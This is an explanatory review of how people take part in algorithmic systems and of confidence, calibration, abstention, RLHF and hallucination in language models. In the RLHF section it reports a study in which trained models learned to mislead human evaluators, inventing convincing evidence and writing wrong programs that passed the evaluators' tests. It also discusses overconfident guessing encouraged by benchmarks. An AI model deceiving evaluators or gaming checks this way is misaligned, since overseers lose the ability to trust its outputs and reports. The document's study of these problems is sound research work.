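# Human involvement in algorithms, and training models to recognise their own errors

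## Where do people take part in an algorithm, and how is its uncertainty measured?

Human involvement in algorithms covers what people do to build, run, check and correct the automated systems that now read medical scans, rank job applicants, assess benefit claims and write software. All of these systems make mistakes. Bad data causes some, but Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), an essay on the economics of automated decisions, argued that even routine predictions from unbiased data would contain errors, because no amount of data captures a complex and changing world. As safeguards, engineers and regulators have proposed that people shape the system and check its output, and that developers train it to indicate when its output is likely to be wrong.

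### One system, from goal to appeal

People can take part after an algorithm has produced its output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that analyses a head CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding in the brain. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the scan with that output in view.

Before anyone writes code, the developer and the hospital choose a goal. They decide whether the tool will sort the queue or propose a diagnosis, and whether a missed bleed is worse than a false alarm. They can also decide not to build it. The Robohub essay offers a rule for how accurate the tool must be. If a right answer earns a reward *r* and a wrong one incurs a penalty *p*, an algorithm with accuracy *a* is worth using only when *a*/(1 − *a*) is greater than *p*/*r*. If the penalty is fifty times the reward, accuracy has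 to exceed 98%. A film recommender can be wrong most of the time and still be worth using, because its mistakes do almost no harm.

Developers next collect past scans, and clinicians label each one as showing a bleed or not. The model has only these labels to learn from about what counts as a bleed, so anyone who changes a label changes what the model learns. The choice of scans also affects what it learns. The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary code from Singapore's data protection regulator, warns against datasets that omit people the system will later be used on, and against recording devices that skew every entry in the same direction.

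During training, engineers pick a type of model, adjust its parameters until its outputs match the labels, compare several candidates and keep one. Testers then run that model on new scans and compare the results across groups of patients. They can reject the model, send it back for more data or shift the balance between misses and false alarms. Suade Labs, a firm whose software prepares regulatory reports for banks, had tuned its model to give more false alarms and fewer misses. Its user research found that some customers wanted the opposite, so the firm made the balance adjustable.

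Once the tool is in use, different people have different powers over it. In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe, a radiologist can override individual outputs and rewrite individual reports. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a decline in performance over time. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the vendor.

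People affected by a decision can take part at the last stage, by challenging it. European data protection law gives them the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision, as the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes. This right covers decisions that software makes alone, so it applies more clearly to a refused loan applicant than to a patient whose doctor read the scan. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, adds that an algorithm's stated uncertainty gives the affected person grounds for appeal. A successful appeal reverses one decision, but it improves the model only if someone adds the correction to the training data.

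### In, on and over the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields, each of which used it differently. In aviation, the human was a user, such as a pilot, who had to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was someone who authorised a consequential action, such as a commander, and in machine learning it was someone whose feedback trained the model, such as an annotator.

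*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person makes or approves the decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts anyway while a person watches and can step in. On a screen, the difference may be as small as whether the person sees an "approve" button or a "cancel" button with a timer. One person can also hold both positions. A driver who must confirm every lane change is in the loop for lane changes, but on the loop for a route that the car picks and the driver can overrule. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to be in or on the loop, although someone can still adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

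People over the loop set the aims and limits of a whole system and review its results in bulk, without handling individual cases. The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms, but Shepherdson (2026), in *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, separates them. His examples of people over the loop are a committee that reviews risky uses before launch and senior managers who can expand, pause or retire a system. Baum and Laux would class much of this as "on the loop", which for them includes correction made periodically or in advance. The separate term is worth keeping because some people control a system without seeing individual cases, such as a hospital committee that can withdraw a tool from every ward but never looks at a scan.

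Putting a person in the loop for every decision would be slow and expensive. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute without human involvement, since a poor match between driver and passenger rarely hurts anyone. According to the Robohub essay, checking a share *k* of decisions pays only when (*r* + *p*)(1 − *a*)*k* exceeds the cost of the checkers. As accuracy rises, checkers find fewer errors and their cost becomes harder to justify. The formula assumes that they correct every error in the decisions they check, but the essay acknowledges that people are not so reliable.

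Being in the loop does not guarantee oversight. A clerk who approves every output without reading it is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because nothing leaves the office without the clerk's approval. But they don't consider the clerk an overseer, because oversight requires preparation and a real capacity to intervene. One threat to that capacity is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking.

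### Confidence, calibration and coverage

If people cannot check every output, they need to know which ones are most doubtful. Confidence is the probability a model gives, in numbers or words, that its output is correct. An image classifier typically computes a score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability is used as its confidence.

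Developers can then set a confidence threshold below which the model should decline to answer (abstention) or pass the case to a person (deferral). Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), the model returns its answer *h*(*x*) to a case *x* when the confidence *g*(*x*) is at least the threshold *τ*, and abstains otherwise. Raising *τ* lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate among answered cases, provided that confidence is higher where the model is right.

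Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove correct. Of all the cases to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) defines as a weighted sum. An evaluator sorts cases into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of all cases:

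calibration error = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − confidence|

Take a model that has answered 1,000 cases.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 400 | 240 | 60% | 0.20 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. Over all 1,000 cases the model makes 30 + 160 = 190 errors, a rate of 19%. With a threshold of 90% it answers only the 600 confident cases and gets 30 of them wrong, so the error rate among answered cases falls to 5% at 60% coverage. But the model also withholds 240 right answers along with the 160 wrong ones, and someone else has to handle all 400 cases.

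*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits C. K. Chow with working out, in 1970, the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. It also reports a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose image classifier had a 2% error rate when it answered for 60% of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The measure was lenient, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.

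Improving a model's calibration does not necessarily improve its choice of when to abstain. Suppose a developer recalibrates the model in the table by relabelling every "80%" as "60%". The calibration error drops to zero, but the same 600 cases still rank highest, so error at 60% coverage stays at 5%. Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling confidence rarely changes the order of the cases, and this order determines which ones the model answers. They compare real models with a perfect ordering, which places every right answer ahead of every wrong one. The model in the table has 810 right answers, so a perfect ordering would let it answer 600 cases with no errors.

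A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Suppose it gives all 1,000 cases a confidence of 81%, and exactly 81% of its answers are right. Its calibration error is zero, but no confidence threshold can separate the safe cases from the risky ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out the same defect in a weather forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every morning. Both lack sharpness, the degree to which the stated probabilities distinguish between cases.

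*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives an equation that holds both qualities. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and take the average squared distance between that score and the stated confidence. Then:

mean squared error = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + miscalibration

For the model in the table this comes to 0.1539 − 0.0294 + 0.0160 = 0.1405. For the model that always gives 81% it is 0.1539 − 0 + 0 = 0.1539. Lower is better. The overconfident model beats the perfectly calibrated one because it separates its cases.

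### What a single probability hides

A confidence of 60% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Gray distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Among loan applicants with the same finances, some will default and others will not, and collecting more records of the same kind will not remove this aleatory uncertainty. A lender may also hold very few records on a minority group, and more data would reduce that epistemic uncertainty. A cautious algorithm that combines both into one number turns the group away because it lacks data about them, and it cannot report that this is the reason.

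Gray recommends reporting a range. A screening tool for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep, estimated a risk of 30.9% for one set of inputs. A range of 29% to 33% would suggest that the estimate is stable, but a range of 5% to 95% would give the doctor reason to ignore the tool.

Missing knowledge is most harmful when a model is given data unlike its training data. A classifier that has only the labels "bleed" and "no bleed" must divide its probability between them, even for a scan from an unfamiliar machine or a picture of a knee. If some feature of the image accompanied "no bleed" in training, the model can assign that label 99% confidence. Calibration tests will miss the problem as long as the test scans come from the same hospitals as the training scans. If the model in the table were used at a new hospital, the accuracy of its most confident answers might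 fall to 80% while its stated confidence stayed at 95%. All 600 cases would still clear the threshold, but 120 of them would be wrong instead of 30. Rabanser and Papernot treat such shifts in the data as a separate source of error that needs its own remedy in training.

In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) attributes the failure to unusual light and an unusual obstacle, both rare in the training data. It adds that even a system that registers high uncertainty may not hand over control, particularly if nobody has built a mechanism for doing so.

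An algorithm's confidence is sometimes lower on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Computer scientists writing in The Conversation observed that many face-analysis algorithms give lower confidence scores for women's faces and darker faces. Systems from US companies also tend to be less accurate on those faces, so a confidence threshold could send many of the doubtful cases to a person.

The two safeguards thus depend on people catching errors and on models being able to signal them. Among the 1,000 cases, if radiologists take over the 400 doubtful scans and read 90% of them correctly, total errors fall from 190 to 70. If they accept the model's suggestion every time, the total stays at 190. In either case, the 30 errors among the confident answers reach patients unless someone also checks the scans that the model marked as safe.

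## How do people's judgements shape a model, and does training keep their doubts?

The people whose labels and ratings train a model are often unsure of their judgements. An annotator may be unsure what a blurred scan shows, and a rater comparing two chatbot answers may find them about equal. Developers can record this uncertainty or discard it. Even when they record it well, a later stage of training can erase it from the model.

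### Labels that keep disagreement

Suppose 100 people look at a blurry photograph, and 70 of them label it "cat" and 30 "dog". Under majority voting the developer records "cat". The training target is then 1 for cat and 0 for dog, exactly as for a photograph on which all 100 agreed. This is a hard label. A soft label keeps the split, with targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Classifiers usually train by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy, which for this photograph is:

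loss = −0.7 × log(probability of cat) − 0.3 × log(probability of dog)

The loss is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 70%. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%, so training pushes the model towards certainty about an image that people disagreed on.

Pooled votes can still hide doubt. If each of the 100 people is only 51% sure of "cat", they all vote "cat" and the soft label gives "cat" a probability of 1. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) of the University of Cambridge therefore asked each annotator for probabilities. They recruited 248 people to sort 1,000 small photographs into ten categories. Earlier annotators had disagreed about most of these photographs. Each person named the most likely category and gave it a probability, could do the same for a second category,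 and marked any that were definitely wrong. The researchers spread each person's remaining probability over the categories that person had not ruled out, then averaged the results for each image.

They then compared classifiers trained on these labels with classifiers trained on an older set, for which about 51 people per image had each cast a single vote. The new labels did about as well with only six people per image. Calibration error was 0.203, against 0.201 for the pooled votes and 0.277 for hard labels. The new labels required fewer people but more total time. An annotator needed a median of 32 seconds to give probabilities and 1.8 seconds to cast a vote, so an image took 192 seconds with six people giving probabilities and about 92 seconds with 51 people voting. Using fewer people for longer makes most sense in a field like radiology, where qualified annotators are hard to find.

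A model also has to be able to use the doubt that people express. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied models that predict recognisable features of a bird, such as wing colour, and use them to identify the species. A person can correct a feature, and the model recalculates. The team had 89 people use probabilities to describe 28 features in each of two photographs, and fed the 4,984 answers to the models as corrections. The models handled them poorly, as some corrections fixed a wrong prediction of the species but others made a correct prediction wrong.

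Training on uncertain labels repaired part of the damage. These labels came from an older dataset whose annotators had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The researchers had to assign a probability to "probably", and in some tests their choice changed accuracy dramatically. Most people in the new study were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly so, and as a group they overestimated large probabilities and underestimated small ones. *How sure is sure?*, a University of Cambridge news article on the study, reported that human involvement lowered the combined system's overall performance.

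### Asking people about the doubtful cases

Because expert time is scarce, a developer can use active learning, which selects cases for experts to label based on the model's uncertainty. The developer trains a model on a small labelled set, runs it on a large unlabelled pool, sends the cases it is least confident about to the experts, adds their labels and trains again. If there are 10,000 unlabelled head scans and a radiologist has time to label 200, a scan that the model gives a 52% chance of showing a bleed goes to the radiologist before one it gives a 97% chance.

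The method misses cases where the model is confidently wrong. If the model wrongly gives a scan from an unfamiliar machine 99% for "no bleed", the scan stays in the pool, although the model would learn more from its label than from most. Adding some randomly chosen cases to each batch gives such scans a chance of reaching an expert. If an image is ambiguous, the radiologist will be unsure too, and Collins, Raman and colleagues warn against asking people about cases that are hard for both them and the model. When this happens, soft labels at least record the ambiguity. Collins, Bhatt and Weller suggest combining soft labels with selective querying, so that annotators spend the 32 seconds only on images that need it.

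### From paired answers to a reward

Labels work when a question has a short list of possible answers. A request to explain a lease or write a condolence letter has no such list, so developers of language models ask people to compare answers instead.

Development begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. The result is a base model. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Preference training follows. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a pair of scores into a predicted choice:

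probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is 0.85 higher, it predicts that 70% of raters will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

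A reward model can preserve the raters' disagreement. If 70 of 100 people prefer A to B, a gap of 0.85 between the two scores represents that split. Reinforcement learning then tends to erase the disagreement, because A has the higher score and a model that only maximises reward will produce A every time. Developers usually limit this with a penalty, of strength *β*, for drifting from the starting model. If that model was equally likely to write A or B, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives A odds of e^(0.85/*β*) to 1. These odds match the raters' 70 to 30 split at *β* = 1 but rise to nearly 5,000 to 1 at *β* = 0.1.

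The same arithmetic applies to factual questions. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on each of a group of questions, and that answer is right for 70% of them. If the model is then rewarded for correct answers, it gets the highest reward by always giving its most likely answer. Training therefore moves that answer's probability towards 100%, although it is still right for only 70% of the questions.

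Raters' tastes can add to this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by attaching a made-up confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When language models trained with such rewards were asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, they gave mostly high scores, whereas the same models had used more of the scale before preference training.

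The experiment does not show where the reward models got this bias. Their training data rarely contained explicit confidence scores, so a preference for an assured tone may have carried over to the scores. In an early example of rewarding honest confidence, Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by retraining the reward model to favour high confidence only on the better answers.

### What happens to calibration

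OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign of the problem. It plotted the model's calibration on the same multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, which includes all the stages after pre-training. GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before post-training, but the match was significantly worse afterwards. The plots covered one model and do not show how much of the change came from preference training rather than the other stages.

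Wen and colleagues examined a related failure, in which training a model made people worse at spotting its errors. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but its correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering test, from 47% to 70% in another and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

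When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of an imitation of human ratings, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This indicates that the flawed reward caused much of the problem. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had limited time, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

A later paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), explains why base models start out well calibrated. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by lowering that probability. Pre-training should therefore remove such gaps, provided the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. The team sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across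 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models replying in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, and when base models wrote out their reasoning first.

The largest reported deterioration is in *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. Its counts show the effect of having a system answer only when its confidence is at least 95%.

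| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Calibration error | Coverage at the 95% threshold | Errors among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 45.9% | 0.042 | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 37.9% | 0.400 | 31% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | 55.3% | 0.018 | 6% | 3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, tuned | 45.6% | 0.262 | 25% | 11% |

A confidence threshold that let through one error in forty with the base version of Qwen3-8B lets through one in four after tuning. Across the five pairs, the number of errors at 95% confidence or above rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The size of that increase is uncertain because accuracy also fell, by 8 to 11 points, and the tuned models received their questions in a chat format that the base models did not. With identical prompts, the number rose by a factor of 4 to 14 in three pairs. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with confident errors in Qwen3-8B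 rising from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 in the test of prompts. Still, all of the comparisons show an increase.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this more cleanly on four families of open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. On 500 multiple-choice questions, preference training raised average confidence relative to accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fixed number before converting them to probabilities, removed nearly all of the added miscalibration. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as it had before preference training, so the training had inflated these models' confidence without making it much less informative. A developer with access to the probabilities and a set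 of labelled questions can correct this inflation, but someone reading a chatbot's reply cannot.

Open-ended answers may lose more of the model's uncertainty. When Huang and colleagues asked tuned models the same questions again, the models repeated the same false answer in 68% of their confident errors. A common check for errors looks for disagreement among repeated answers, but its score for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance.

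Human raters cannot be the only cause, because overconfidence also grows when no person judges the answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that overconfidence increased during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable solutions, although the models were already badly overconfident on such problems. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on one 4-billion-parameter model across seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning kept confidence close to accuracy, while reinforcement learning and DPO made the model overconfident. Both results fit the way reward favours the most likely answer, however doubtful it is.

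The chat format also contributes to overconfidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), tuned models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to developers, who optimise for accuracy, rarely measure calibration and use tests that reward guessing.

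*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning have poorly calibrated confidence before they begin to reason. But after they finish reasoning, their confidence is a better guide to which answers to keep than that of models trained by supervised fine-tuning or by distillation from another model. A developer therefore has to test calibration at the point where the system will use the model's confidence.

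### Letting the public write the rules

Annotators and raters judge individual outputs under instructions that somebody else wrote, but members of the public can also help write those instructions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does part of the raters' work. The model compares two answers using a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", from a written list called the constitution. Its choices are then used in preference training.

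The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that the training could not carry out. Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off just above that example, at 0.723.

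About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, asked for answers adapted to people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored practically the same on general knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The standard model was slightly more harmless, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

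A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each to enter the constitution, a much higher bar than the "kind of majority rule" that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes. Contested statements were left out, and the constitution did not record the votes against those that passed, much as a hard label doesn't show a split vote. The organisers noted that they could instead have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training, which is closer to using a soft label.

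The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its new rules. *C3AI* (2025) later observed that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. One principle the public added was to avoid giving information without high confidence that it was valid. When the researchers showed this principle to the public's model, it replied in agreement, but none of their tests measured its calibration.

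## Why do language models guess when they do not know?

Language models often answer questions even when they do not know the answer, which makes their overconfidence more harmful. In November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and all three got it wrong. ChatGPT said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Researchers call such plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations.

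The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a Nature paper by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pre-training leads a model to produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and that developers then pick models using tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

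### Writing valid text and recognising it

The first part of the argument turns a language model into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the examples are valid texts, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, the classifier accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 in the paper links the model's mistakes on this test to the falsehoods it writes:

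error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid texts. It is usually tiny compared with |E|, since a person has one birthday and 364 dates that are not. The term δ measures a weak kind of calibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often such texts occur in the training source. Pre-training keeps δ small for the same reason that it leaves base models well calibrated.

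The factor of two comes from the falsehoods that the classifier wrongly accepts. Each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice its share of the test. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts. A calibrated model puts about the same share of its output below the cut-off as the training source does. Valid texts below the cut-off can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so the rest of the output there must be false.

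Suppose a model faces 100 questions about birthdays, one per person. It always answers 80 correctly. For the other 20, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each day gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the valid examples, or 10% of the whole test. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate in writing of 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

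A model can escape this bound by replying "I don't know" to everything. It would write no falsehoods, but its δ would be large, because such replies are far rarer in the training text. The theorem therefore explains why base models hallucinate, but does not prove that every language model must. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated in the sense that δ measures. It could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, by declining doubtful questions and stating accurate confidence in its other answers.

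Missing knowledge is only one source of such errors. Language models used to be trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. A trigram model cannot determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. It must get at least half of such cases wrong, however much text it is trained on. Similarly, modern models have trouble counting the letters in a word because they process text in chunks longer than a letter.

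### Facts that appear only once

In the birthday example, the model lacked 20% of the dates. Kalai and colleagues estimate this share in practice using the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. They expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions if 20% of the birthday statements in its training data are about someone whose birthday appears only once.

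The model may have memorised the birthdays that were mentioned only once. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how often the next observation would be something new. If one in five birthday statements in the training text was about a person mentioned only once, about one in five further questions will be about a person the text never mentions. A model that answers those questions as readily as its training text states birthdays has to invent the dates.

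The exact bound, Theorem 3, subtracts some corrections. With *N* training examples it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and a δ of zero, the bound is about 18.9%. With a million examples it falls to 7.7%, so the simple rule works only for very large datasets. The paper proves that some calibrated model gets very close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much higher.

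The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, and assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because every capital appears many times in that data. References to books and articles fit the theory less well, because they also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing them, sometimes in documents that lawyers file in court. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

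### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Although developers can reduce hallucination after pre-training, Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists because the best-known tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore maximises its expected score by always guessing, since even a small chance of being right is worth more than zero. Better models and web search will not remove this incentive, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find.

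The researchers looked at ten tests from popular leaderboards, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. That test, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

A penalty for errors changes the best choice, much as it does in the Robohub essay's rule for when an algorithm is worth using. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*L* and abstaining scores 0. The expected score for answering with confidence *p* is then *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so the model should answer only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies the formula to a model that is 60% sure.

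| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A model can have higher accuracy than another and still make far more errors. Two OpenAI models were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini −5.

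### Stating the penalty in the question

Test designers have long used penalties to discourage guessing, but a model is not told about a penalty that is applied only at scoring. The right penalty also depends on the question, because a wrong guess about an abbreviation does little harm, whereas one about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question itself. The rule might be that each error loses 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. Under either rule, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

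They want developers to add such rules to the main tests instead of creating more tests for hallucination, which rarely influence leaderboards. When they told the two OpenAI models that there was no penalty and to always give a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's caution no longer counted against it.

In a case study on SimpleQA, the researchers asked whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows results without and with this check for four models that were at or near the frontier when tested in February 2026. The figure for wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score with a penalty of 1.

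| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Wrong answers, no rule stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. Under a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every score.

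Much of this benefit comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the prompt states it. When the researchers applied the same penalty without stating it, the check again raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule did help the models without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. When the rule stated that errors carried no penalty, the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and it improved accuracy by one or two points.

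At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so they were badly overconfident about the answers they gave. The case study does not test the paper's claim about causes. It shows which scoring rules would favour a cautious model, but nobody trained models under the two kinds of rule to compare how often they hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so questions without one are closer to everyday use.

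### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Open rubrics work as intended only if models adjust to the number in the rule. Moon tested this on the small open models whose confidence had risen with preference training. The main experiment put 500 trivia questions to 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts gave only the rule from Kalai and colleagues, while others added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

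| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a model that followed the rule would abstain more as the threshold rose. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

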